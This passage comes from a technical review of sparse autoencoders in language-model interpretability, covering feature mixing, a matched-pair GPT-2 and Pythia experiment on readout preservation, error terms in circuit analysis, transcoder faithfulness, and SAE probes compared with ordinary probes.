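where each $p$ is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. In words, $j$ must occur with $i$ more often than without it. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, not on their correlation. If $i$ is present in 60% of all inputs and independent of $j$, the joint feature pays. If $i$ is present in 1% of all inputs but 40% of those with $j$, the two are strongly correlated and it doesn't.

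That seems to conflict with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiment, in which features mixed only with features they were correlated with, even though uncorrelated features also occurred together. Biases may explain the difference. Mencattini and colleagues set all biases to zero, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs had a decoder bias that could supply the average activation, so that the features had to capture only deviations from it.

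They also trained TopK SAEs on 20 concepts in six dimensions, with a penalty on mixing. Cleaner features came with a higher error at a given rate, or a higher rate at a given error. The pattern doesn't depend on the concepts' directions being perpendicular, since 20 directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which SAEs fully recover the true features only if those features are extremely sparse. This also fits the pattern, because very rare concepts seldom occur together unless one implies the other.

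Mencattini and colleagues infer that reducing mixing without increasing rate or error requires different training data, not a different architecture or optimiser. That follows only if the SAE is already the best possible for its rate and error, and nobody knows how close trained SAEs are to that optimum. They also measure distortion as plain squared error, so their results don't show whether making features cleaner must increase readout distortion or output KL.

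Finally, they reason that a good measure of mixing should reflect the trade-off, and use the theory to test nine SAEBench scores. They compare pairs of SAEs where one has both a lower rate and a lower error, and they expect that one to look more mixed. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, it looked less mixed in 89% of pairs under description scoring and 35% under sparse probing, where chance would give 50%.

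But the theorem doesn't predict the outcome for individual pairs. It concerns the best SAE within each set of limits, and one trained SAE can be sparser, more accurate and cleaner than another. Many of the pairs probably compare a larger dictionary with a smaller one, since enlarging the dictionary is the easiest way to lower both rate and error. Description scores tend to rise with dictionary size, which would explain the 89% even if the measure is sound.

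## One experiment that measured all three goals

Two kinds of SAE usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them seldom shows what caused a gain or loss on a particular goal. In July 2026, Deshpande reported a more controlled comparison, using pairs of SAEs that differed only in whether their loss included readout distortion. Deshpande tested the pairs on readouts, behaviour and concepts.

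### Three matched pairs

The main experiment used the residual stream of GPT-2 small after block 8. Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features and an average of 32 active per token. In each pair, the conventional SAE minimised squared error alone, while the decoder-preserving SAE also minimised readout distortion for random targets, with a weight of $\gamma = 1/32$. The two SAEs in each pair started from the same random weights and trained on the same 100 million tokens of web text in the same order.

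The pairs have to match in reconstruction and sparsity because an SAE with less error or more active features would tend to preserve readouts better anyway. These pairs matched very closely: the decoder-preserving SAEs had 0.1–0.3% less squared error than their partners, and L0 differed by at most 0.011 features.

Deshpande chose the weight before training these pairs, by testing seven weights between 1/32 and 1 in shorter runs of 25 million tokens. The rule was to take the smallest weight that cut readout distortion by at least 10% without raising squared error by more than 1%. The final tests used different text, so the weight can't have been picked to suit them.

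Larger values of the weight $\gamma$ preserved readouts better but made the reconstruction worse. At $\gamma = 0.25$, readout distortion fell by 24%, while squared error rose by 7%. At $\gamma = 1/32$, the decoder-preserving SAE was better on both measures.

The extra term made each SAE training step 21% slower, not counting the time to run the language model, and used about 6 MiB more memory. End-to-end training takes much more compute.

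### A broad but uneven gain in readouts

Deshpande measured readout distortion on 16,384 new tokens, divided into groups of 128. Distortion was 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8% lower for the decoder-preserving SAEs. It was still lower when Deshpande changed the ridge penalty, the group size or the method of assigning tokens to groups.

These are averages over all possible random targets. Deshpande also sampled 4,096 individual targets and compared the two SAEs on each, counting a difference as clear if it exceeded 5% of the conventional SAE's average distortion in that group.

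| Result for a random target | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| Clearly better with the decoder-preserving SAE | 67.0–69.4% |
| Clearly better with the conventional SAE | 8.7–10.0% |
| No clear difference | 21.8–22.9% |

In every group, some targets did better with the conventional SAE. The targets that gained also varied from pair to pair. The share that clearly gained in all three pairs was 32.7%, close to the 31.8% expected if the pairs were unrelated. A user interested in one particular variable therefore can't assume that it will gain.

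Random targets also give little information about the variables people care about. A user can instead name those variables in the task prior. Deshpande tested this on artificial data with sparse, overlapping features and evaluated it on new combinations of the declared tasks. Readout distortion on these combinations was 25.3% lower than for conventional SAEs.

Surprisingly, the median reduction stayed between 23.9% and 26.6% as the relative weight on the declared tasks rose from 0.25 to 4. In the simplified problem without sparsity, enough extra weight makes the best reconstruction switch from one direction to another, but no such switch appeared here. The theory therefore gives little guidance on how to set the weight for a real SAE.

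Deshpande has not yet tried a declared task family on a language model. On the artificial data, the random-target version cut distortion by a median of 15.5% but raised squared error by 12.4%, so the tradeoff-free improvement in GPT-2 may not appear everywhere.

### Ordinary text and a task with names

Deshpande tested behaviour by splicing each SAE into GPT-2 at block 8 and running the model on 2,048 new passages of 256 tokens. In the three pairs, output KL with the decoder-preserving SAE was 0.991, 0.974 and 0.978 times its value with the conventional SAE. All three pairs passed a noninferiority test, which was designed to show that the new SAE is not meaningfully worse and used a limit of 1.01 fixed beforehand.

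The results were different on indirect-object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small works. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other one in 99.3% of cases.

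The original model was right on 99.66% of Deshpande's 2,048 prompts. With the decoder-preserving SAE spliced in, accuracy was 2.39, 0.88 and 1.51 percentage points lower than with the conventional one, a net loss of 49, 18 and 31 prompts. GPT-2 small scored only 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), probably because of different prompts or stricter scoring, so accuracy figures from different studies aren't comparable.

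Both results can be true because sentences like these are rare in ordinary text, so even a large rise in output KL on them would barely change the average.

The SAE's position may explain why this task suffered. Wang and colleagues traced the skill to 26 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some heads detect the repeated name. Others, in layers 7 and 8, pass on a signal to avoid it, and heads in layers 9 and 10 then copy the remaining name to the output. If Deshpande's blocks are also numbered from zero, the SAE sits between the heads that send the signal and the heads that use it.

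The copying heads read this signal with fixed weights. If the SAE distorts it slightly, a refitted probe may still find it, but the heads may attend to the wrong name. The model has spare copying heads, and when Wang and colleagues disabled the main ones, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%. But spare heads in later layers read the same reconstruction, so they protect less against a distorted signal than against a missing head.

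This explanation is untested. One test would be to put the exact signal back into the reconstruction and see whether the lost accuracy returns.

### Concepts in Pythia-160M

Deshpande tested concept recovery on a different model, Pythia-160M, with one pair of SAEs trained on 25 million tokens. The two SAEs' squared errors differed by 0.3%. The test used the 113 labelled tasks from sae-probes, grouped into 60 families of related concepts, and limited each probe to five features.

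The score was the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The decoder-preserving SAE scored 0.0039 lower on average, so its probes ranked about four more pairs in every thousand in the wrong order. It did better on 29 of the 60 families, so its losses on the others tended to be larger than its gains.

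Deshpande's 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0069 to −0.0012. Deshpande calculated it by resampling the 60 families with replacement 10,000 times and computing the average difference each time. The interval shows that the deficit doesn't depend on a few unusual families. Deshpande also repeated the probing with ten random seeds, and the difference was negative every time.

But all these calculations used the same two SAEs, so they cannot show what would happen if Deshpande trained another pair. In Chanin's data on the four similar Matryoshka SAEs described earlier, the design accounted for 25% of the variance in five-feature sae-probes scores, the training seed for 9%, and changes from one checkpoint to the next for 66%. So the sign of a difference as small as 0.0039 could plausibly depend on when training stopped.

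One pair is enough to refute the claim that better readout preservation always makes concepts easier to find in a few features, but not to show that better preservation usually makes them harder to find. Deshpande did no more training runs because the plan was to continue only if the first result was favourable, and it wasn't.

The same test included probes on the full reconstruction, and these did about equally well with both SAEs. This is a bigger problem for the method than the small loss on sparse probes. In a single Pythia pair, readout distortion for random targets fell by 9.1%, but there was no visible benefit for real labels. Low distortion doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate, and the theory doesn't cover the logistic probes used here. Still, there is no evidence yet that this SAE gives better probes for language or sentiment.

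Small changes to an SAE often leave such probes unaffected. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a fine-tuned SAE for Pythia-160M that reconstructed activations better than the original. On each of eight tasks, probes on its full code scored within 0.3 percentage points of probes on the original's, about as much as scores varied between random seeds.

### How far three pairs can go

Deshpande's intervals for GPT-2, like those for Pythia, show how much the results might change with other text or prompts, but not with other training runs. A rough check is to treat the three pairs as a random sample of possible runs and calculate an ordinary t-interval for the average difference. All the figures below compare the decoder-preserving SAE with its partner.

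| Measure | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout distortion | −10.6% | −11.4% | −10.8% | −11.9% to −10.0% |
| Output KL on ordinary text | −1.0% | −2.6% | −2.2% | −4.0% to +0.2% |
| Accuracy on names, in points | −2.4 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −3.5 to +0.3 |

The gain in readouts is well established for this model and layer. Output KL still passes the noninferiority test, but the evidence that it improves is weaker. The loss on names is likely but not certain, because three runs are not quite enough to rule out an average effect of zero. A few more pairs would probably settle it, and all of Deshpande's robustness and optimisation tests took only 1.1 hours on one graphics processor.

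These effects can't be weighed against each other by size. For example, the 11% reduction in readout distortion and the 1.6-point loss in accuracy have different units and matter to different users. For someone whose application depends on choosing the right name, the accuracy loss could outweigh everything else in the table.

### Missing comparisons

Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and nearly all the evidence comes from one layer of one model. Distortion fell by more than 10% in block 4 of GPT-2 as well, but only in one pair.

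It is also unclear whether training needs to refit probes at every step. In theory, the readout term mainly stops very strong directions from dominating. A fixed reweighting of the squared error, calculated once from the activation covariance, might do the same more simply. Deshpande tried two such baselines. One imitated the levelling off of strong directions and changed readout distortion by less than 1%. The other, whitening, which gives all directions equal variance, raised it by about 12%.

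This apparent win for refitting came from an unfair comparison. The decoder-preserving SAE in this test used the larger weight of 0.25 and had about 7% more squared error than a conventional SAE, whereas the levelling-off baseline had only about 1% more. Deshpande then tried to find versions of that baseline with 6–8% more error than the conventional SAE, but all five candidates had roughly 10% less.

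If a different loss can reduce squared error by 10%, the conventional SAE was probably still far from its best after 25 million tokens, so some of the differences between losses at this stage might reflect how fast each SAE learns. The main GPT-2 pairs trained for four times as long, but Chanin's SAEs trained on 300 million to 1.5 billion tokens.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, saw this with another change to SAE training. They trained SAEs on the scores that Qwen2.5-0.5B gives to six emotion labels, and on a rescaled version of the same information. Rescaling improved the explained variance of the scores by 0.0198 after 60 passes through the data, but by only 0.0016 after 1,000 passes. Nobody has checked whether the gain in readout preservation shrinks in the same way.

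Deshpande's attempt to extend the result to JumpReLU SAEs produced no usable comparison. Training targeted an L0 near 32, but all four settings gave values between 35.6 and 38.6, and up to about half of the features were never active. Deshpande rejected these SAEs without looking at their readouts, which avoided picking a favourable result afterwards. The evidence is limited to SAEs that directly fix the number of active features.

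### Conflict or independence

In the three GPT-2 pairs, with reconstruction error held almost constant, readouts improved substantially while output KL changed little and got no worse. These results don't show a conflict between readout preservation and average behaviour, or that improving one causes the other to improve.

The name task comes closer to a conflict, since every pair gained on readouts and lost accuracy. But Deshpande tested only one alternative to the conventional loss, which isn't enough to establish a trade-off. If better readouts harm this behaviour, raising the weight on readout distortion should lower accuracy further. Adding output KL to the loss would also test whether accuracy can recover while the readouts stay preserved. Neither result has been published. For concepts, the single Pythia pair is compatible with a small conflict or no relationship.

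The data therefore support independence in the limited sense that improving one goal didn't automatically improve the others. No replication or reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The closest later work is by Xiao and Wilson, published in October. They study SAEs placed just before a model's final output, where a matrix turns the activation into a score for each possible token. This matrix stretches some directions much more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an activation error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error along the second. An SAE trained to reduce the error in the scores therefore concentrates on the stretched direction, while one trained without the stretching treats both alike.

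Xiao and Wilson compared the two kinds of training on three small language models, three sets of texts and two sparsity levels. Training without the stretching reconstructed the unstretched activations better in all 18 settings, but training on the scores reconstructed the scores better in 17 of them. Both SAEs received the same information, so the difference came from which errors the loss penalised most. This conflict is clearer than any in Deshpande's data, but it is between two reconstruction targets at a fixed sparsity and training length, not between two of the user's goals.

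On concepts, their results resemble those of the Pythia test. The SAEs that reconstructed the unstretched activations better were not consistently better at detecting a label with a single feature. In all 18 settings, choosing the best direction of the output matrix, which requires no SAE training, worked better than choosing one of the SAE's features.

Experiments with whitening may be more likely to reveal a real conflict between concepts and readouts. Xiao and Wilson cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening the activations before training made SAEs more interpretable but worse at reconstruction. In Deshpande's controls, a whitened loss increased readout distortion. The two methods differ, and neither study measured both effects on the same SAE.

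## Should a user put the frozen model's behaviour first?

In Deshpande's GPT-2 experiment, readouts improved while the model got worse at picking the right name. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 picks names would probably refuse that exchange. Some researchers would go further and put behaviour preservation before the other two goals in general. Their argument has three premises:

1. The user wants to explain this particular model, not the texts it processes.
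2. The features can explain only what the reconstruction contains.
3. Whatever the reconstruction leaves out may matter to the model's later layers.

If all three hold, a user should check that the frozen model behaves the same on the reconstruction before asking what the features mean.

Braun and colleagues make this case for end-to-end training, writing that conventional SAEs "focus on the wrong goal" because a feature can reduce squared error a lot while hardly affecting the model's predictions. A large enough dictionary could even give every data point its own feature. It would then reconstruct the activations perfectly, but we would learn nothing about how the model works. The sceptical opening position in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* is based on a similar idea: interpretability research explained so little of models' performance that it was probably still far from useful.

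Braun and colleagues also answer an objection based on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If an SAE is trained to minimise output KL, a low output KL may no longer show that the SAE is good. They reply that we should prefer explanations that account for more of the network's performance, so it makes sense to train for that directly.

This works only if performance is the whole goal, and their own results suggest it isn't. The SAEs they trained on outputs alone matched the outputs but produced quite different activations at later layers, a failure we would expect from Goodhart's law. Their extra penalty on later-layer differences reduces the problem, but by adding it they concede that the outputs were partly a stand-in for something else.

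### Whose concept is "giraffe"?

Matching behaviour may not satisfy even the first premise. Imagine a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers infer what the user wants and pass on fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers turn those numbers into a picture. These drawing layers represent only shapes and sizes, not giraffes. If we set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, they would draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained none and the first thirty layers could never produce those numbers.

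An SAE trained on activations from the drawing layers, using requests for hundreds of different animals, would probably learn one feature for giraffes and another for elephants, because one active feature per request is sparser than fifty. A larger dictionary might add a feature for fat giraffes. The giraffe feature would pass any test of concept recovery, and the model would still draw a giraffe if the reconstruction were accurate. But the drawing layers don't use the concept "giraffe", which comes from the people who write and label the requests.

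Training on the model's outputs wouldn't necessarily fix this. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Its later layers use colour and shape separately. Suppose each colour and each shape has its own perpendicular direction of length one. Two dictionaries then reconstruct every activation exactly:

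| | Separate features for colours and shapes | One feature per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Active features per object | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty per object | 2 | 1.41 |
| Output KL | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest squared error on red circles, if the training data had none | 0 | 1 (out of 2) |

Output KL and the differences at later layers are zero for both dictionaries, so only the sparsity penalty separates them, and it is lower for the combinations. The Apollo post suggests end-to-end SAEs as one possible remedy, because they use more information about the model, but expresses doubt that any public method handles all of its examples.

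The red circle in the last row can distinguish the dictionaries. An SAE that has learned only the other three combinations reconstructs it poorly, missing at least half of the activation's squared length if the SAE has no biases or negative values. The unicorn would expose the giraffe feature in the same way. A user who wants the model's own concepts should therefore test behaviour on combinations missing from the SAE's training data.

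The drawing model may not be typical, because it does only one thing, while a language model does thousands, only a few of which matter for any one token. An SAE that could represent animals with either 50 attribute features or 1,000 animal features might learn the attributes, because that leaves more of its dictionary for Latin grammar and computer code. Still, good-looking features can clearly come from the data, as they did in the SAEs trained on models with random weights.

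The model can also have "giraffe" as a concept and still divide up animals in other ways. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a language model with a thousand animal directions inside a space of fifty attributes. Some circuits (groups of parts that work together on a task) use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others use furriness to work out that someone with allergies might have a problem.

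No single dictionary can give both the animal features and the attribute features their correct values. Each set alone adds up to the activation $a$, so together they give $2a$. Halving every value fixes the total, but then a circuit that uses only "elephant" appears to get half its input from the elephant feature and half from fifty attribute features.

One reader objected that the attributes are the real units and that an elephant is just a common bundle of them. Bushnaq replied that some circuits use those particular bundles, and that describing these circuits in terms of attributes would make them very hard to recognise. He calls it a guess that real models work like this. If they do, the right dictionary depends on which circuit the user wants to explain. Output KL can't distinguish the animal dictionary from the attribute dictionary, because both preserve behaviour perfectly.

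In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) is less concerned about SAEs. He argues that their features only describe what the activations contain, so a poor choice of features can make the model's computation hard to follow but won't mislead anyone. This is right if a user claims only that the drawing layers' activations contain enough information to identify a giraffe, but a user who concludes that those layers use a giraffe concept to draw has been misled.

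### Adding the error back

There is a trivial way to make a reconstruction carry everything, which is to add back whatever the SAE missed. Write the activation as

$$x=\hat{x}+\varepsilon(x),$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error term. If we splice in $\hat{x}+\varepsilon(x)$ instead of $\hat{x}$, the model receives its original activation and behaves exactly as before, however bad the SAE is.

Take the activation (2.0, −0.5) from the first section, with the frozen neuron that switches on when the second number falls below −0.45:

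| SAE | Reconstruction | Error term | Neuron without the error term | Neuron with it | What the active features describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1.9, −0.4) | (0.1, −0.1) | Off | On | French and future tense |
| TopK | (2.0, 0) | (0, −0.5) | Off | On | French |
| No active features | (0, 0) | (2.0, −0.5) | Off | On | Nothing |

With the error term, all three SAEs reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, but their features explain no more than they did before. Reproducing the behaviour perfectly is therefore not enough to explain it. Bushnaq makes the same point without an error term, noting that the model's own neurons already give a perfect reconstruction.

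Researchers still have a good reason to use error terms in circuit analysis, which tries to find the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. This often involves using many SAEs at once. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* notes that the SAEs' errors then accumulate and nearly destroy the model's performance.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore treated the errors as parts of the circuit. They trained SAEs for Pythia-70M on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention layers and the MLPs (the blocks of neurons between attention layers). The errors made up 1–15% of the variance. To find a circuit, they did the following:

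1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score $m$, such as how much more likely the model finds "are" than "is".
2. For each feature and each error term, estimate how much $m$ would change if it took its value from the other input.
3. Keep those with a large effect as the nodes of the circuit $C$, and set everything else to its average value.

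The share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything set to its average. Marks and colleagues call this share "faithfulness", but it covers only one task and allows error terms, so it is a much weaker condition than behaviour preservation.

SAE circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. But removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. This did more harm than removing those of the attention layers and MLPs, probably because later layers get all their information through the residual stream. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern, and *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* found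 that removing the residual errors from a circuit in Gemma-2-2B completely destroyed the model's performance.

Removing only a few nodes from the circuits eliminated performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. The task therefore depended on the features as well as on the error terms, which nobody could interpret. The circuit that Marks and colleagues examined by hand had 86 nodes and recovered 21% of the model's performance. It gives a plausible but partial account of how Pythia matches a verb to its subject.

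Error terms also make circuits built from worse SAEs look simpler. A worse SAE leaves more information in the error, which counts as a single node however much it contains, so the circuit needs fewer nodes to reach the same performance. In the table above, the SAE with no active features would give the simplest circuit. For this reason, the Gemma 9B project used no error terms. It kept the accumulated error manageable by placing only four SAEs in the residual stream, roughly ten layers apart. One of its circuits used fewer than 20 features to recover 95% of the model's performance on a task.

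### What the size of the error tells a reader

If an explanation does use error terms, a reader needs to know how much they account for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) measured this for attribution graphs, which trace how a model at Anthropic arrived at a particular output. It used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict MLP outputs instead of rebuilding the activation they receive. When these transcoders replaced its MLPs, an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were moderately hard ones that the original had answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

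To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors for that prompt and fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, though they stress that this doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is the same. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since built versions of the method, including some for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

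In an attribution graph, an error term has arrows going out but none coming in, because nothing in the graph explains where it came from. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that a reader can trace all the way back to the prompt. For one representative prompt, the scores were:

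| Replacement for the MLPs | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are almost equally complete, but the second traces much less of the influence back to the prompt, probably because losses compound. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features, 64% of the influence is traceable after two steps and only 41% after four. Graphs built from separate transcoders tend to have longer paths, averaging 3.7 steps against 2.3 in another of the paper's examples. Completeness is therefore more relevant to claims about a single step, while replacement is more relevant to claims about how the model got from the prompt to its answer. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports a similar gap for simplified graphs of two questions about capital cities, with averages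 of 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement.

A good typical score is weak evidence that a transcoder will handle an unusual prompt well. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to handle requests like this worst, and they may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to understand.

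People can also misunderstand features when the error is small. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues first took one feature to mean that a sum ends in 5. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, so it would not have activated on 7 + 8.

A transcoder can reproduce a model's outputs without error and still get the mechanism wrong. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a small model that calculates (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The model's first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly for all 16 input combinations, but it never used its second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in which four features detected the four combinations that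 make the answer true.

One reader argued that such a mistake matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The reply was that two methods can give the same output for every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. That difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the model worked through the intermediate steps, but not to someone who only needs to predict what it will do.

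This problem is smaller for a single SAE, because it replaces only one activation and leaves every calculation before and after it to the frozen model, whereas a transcoder replaces part of the computation. An accurate SAE reconstruction can still suggest the wrong concepts, as with the giraffe, but it can't hide a whole layer's computation.

### Accurate prediction in seven audio models

In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (2026), Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues audited seven frozen audio encoders, models that turn sound into activations for tasks such as recognising speech or music. They trained sparse transcoders to predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's, and checked whether the features matched labelled classes of sound.

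The best transcoders explained 99.8% of the variance in the next layer, but in Whisper-S, a speech model, none of the routes between layers belonged to a single class. Across all transitions between layers, the correlation between variance explained and how specific features were to a single class was only 0.123, so in a linear fit one would account for about 1.5% of the variation in the other.

The result is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't by itself produce clean concepts. It is weaker evidence about behaviour preservation, because "faithful" here means predicting the next layer's activations, and variance explained is a poor guide to a model's outputs. The correlation also pools different encoders. If most of the transcoders predicted almost perfectly, their accuracy would vary too little to show much correlation with anything.

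In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) found features for laughter, whispering and environmental noises in Whisper and HuBERT, another speech model, so the result doesn't mean that Whisper has no interpretable features. But they had to remove 19–27% of the features to erase a concept, so each concept was spread over far more features than concept recovery allows. Batra and colleagues also found that speech encoders spread the evidence for a label over many features, whereas CLAP-HTSAT, which is trained to match sounds with text, needed only about eight on average.

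Another of their findings bears on the third premise. When they corrupted the sound, Whisper-S's output vector kept pointing in much the same direction, but the sparse features that mattered for classification stopped activating, and its classification score fell more than any other model's. Measuring similarity between whole vectors did not reveal the loss of a small part that was very important for classification.

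### How much behaviour a user can reasonably require

Supporters of the behaviour-first argument can accept nearly all of this, because they need only claim that preserving behaviour is necessary for a good explanation, not that it is sufficient. An SAE may preserve behaviour with the wrong features, but features that leave out whatever drives a behaviour can't explain it.

This is convincing for a particular behaviour, but much less so for everything the model does. GPT-4 with OpenAI's largest SAE performed like a model trained with a tenth of the compute, and Bushnaq guesses that most SAEs do as badly or worse, some by a further factor of ten. If an explanation had to preserve all behaviour, no SAE for a large language model would qualify, including those whose features have led to correct predictions.

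Better SAEs may not solve this. Leask and Bussmann (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a complete list of a model's basic features. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and showed that the smaller ones were incomplete. They also trained further SAEs on an SAE's own features and showed that these features weren't basic units. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* raises the possibility that some of the error is irreducible.

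A fixed limit on output KL wouldn't be a good compromise. Bushnaq suggests that the same output KL probably means far more internal damage in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, because a small part of a strong model may be enough to predict most ordinary tokens. If so, a fixed limit would allow more internal damage in stronger models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

It is more reasonable to ask that the SAE preserve the behaviour being explained. A user who wants to explain refusals should splice in the SAE without error terms and check that the model still refuses the same requests, including oddly written ones. If the explanation needs error terms, it should include their share for the prompt being explained, not an average over other text.

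The explanation should also make correct predictions about cases that nobody used to find it. In the Gemma 9B project, for example, the circuit suggested that the model decides whether looking up a name in a Python dictionary will cause an error by checking whether the name has appeared before, without checking whether it appeared as a key. To test this, the researchers wrote a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a stored value and asked for the entry under "Ethan", which should produce an error message. The full model gave the start of that message a probability of 7.8% and gave 66% to the digit 1, the start of a normal answer. The circuit had exposed a real mistake in the frozen model, although it covered only a tiny part of what the model does.

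The effects of changes inside the model are harder to predict. Ameisen and colleagues altered features in both the original model and the error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged much more over later layers. An explanation that correctly predicts how a change affects the next layer may therefore be wrong about how it affects the output.

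*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general standard, borrowed from physics, where a theory of large-scale behaviour can ignore small-scale detail that has little effect on it. An interpretability method would have to come with a stated level of detail and a bound on the influence of whatever it discards, or at least a diagnostic that warns when the discarded part matters. Discarding (0, −0.5), as the TopK reconstruction above does, has no effect on a neuron that responds only to French, but it switches the tense neuron off. The paper offers a research agenda, not a finished method, so for now users have to rely on diagnostics such as splicing and error shares.

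## Should a user put readouts or clean concepts first?

Many SAE users never run the frozen model on a reconstruction. Someone who wants to flag harmful requests or sort documents by topic only needs to know whether a variable can still be recovered. For this user, readout preservation seems the natural first goal. It has an exact definition, it can be measured without interpreting features, and in Deshpande's experiment it improved without making the reconstruction worse.

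However, this user usually also has the original activations and can fit a probe to them. The SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation, so the reconstruction can't contain information the activation lacks. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is why classifiers built on SAEs tend to do worse than ordinary probes.

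The objection is a little weaker for the SAE's code (its feature values) than for its reconstruction. A linear probe can only use information it can get from a weighted sum, and the nonlinear encoder can make more information available that way. In the made-up SAE from the first section, French text and computer code lie at opposite ends of one axis. A user who wants to detect text of either kind can add the two feature values and apply a threshold, but no threshold on a weighted sum of the activation's two numbers picks out both ends. The decoder puts both features back on the same axis, so a linear probe on the reconstruction doesn't have this advantage.

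A probe on the code might also need fewer labelled examples if the SAE already has a feature for the concept being probed. So SAE probes could in principle beat ordinary ones, and researchers have tested whether they do.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the largest comparison of SAE probes with ordinary methods. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's layer-20 activation at the last token. They compared sparse probes on 16 or 128 SAE features with logistic regression and four other ordinary methods, including boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

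If researchers try many SAEs and report whichever does best on the test data, some will win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by imitating someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data:

1. Fit every ordinary method and pick the one with the best score on validation data.
2. Record that method's score on separate test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the available methods, choose again, and see whether the test score improves.

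With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. But adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder settings in which they expected SAEs to help.

| Setting | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
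| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No better than logistic regression on average |
| Unfamiliar test data | Eight tasks with translated or altered texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two settings, validation data would be a poor guide, so they compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

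One of the translated tasks shows how a clear feature can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a feature with the automatic description "mentions of living rooms". The feature's AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences (guessing gives 0.5) but 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. A user who trusted the description would have expected the feature to work in both languages.

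An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE probes were slightly better than ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. That study took each feature's highest value across the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied this approach on 60 tasks, the share of tasks where SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from using more tokens, which doesn't require an SAE.

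### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

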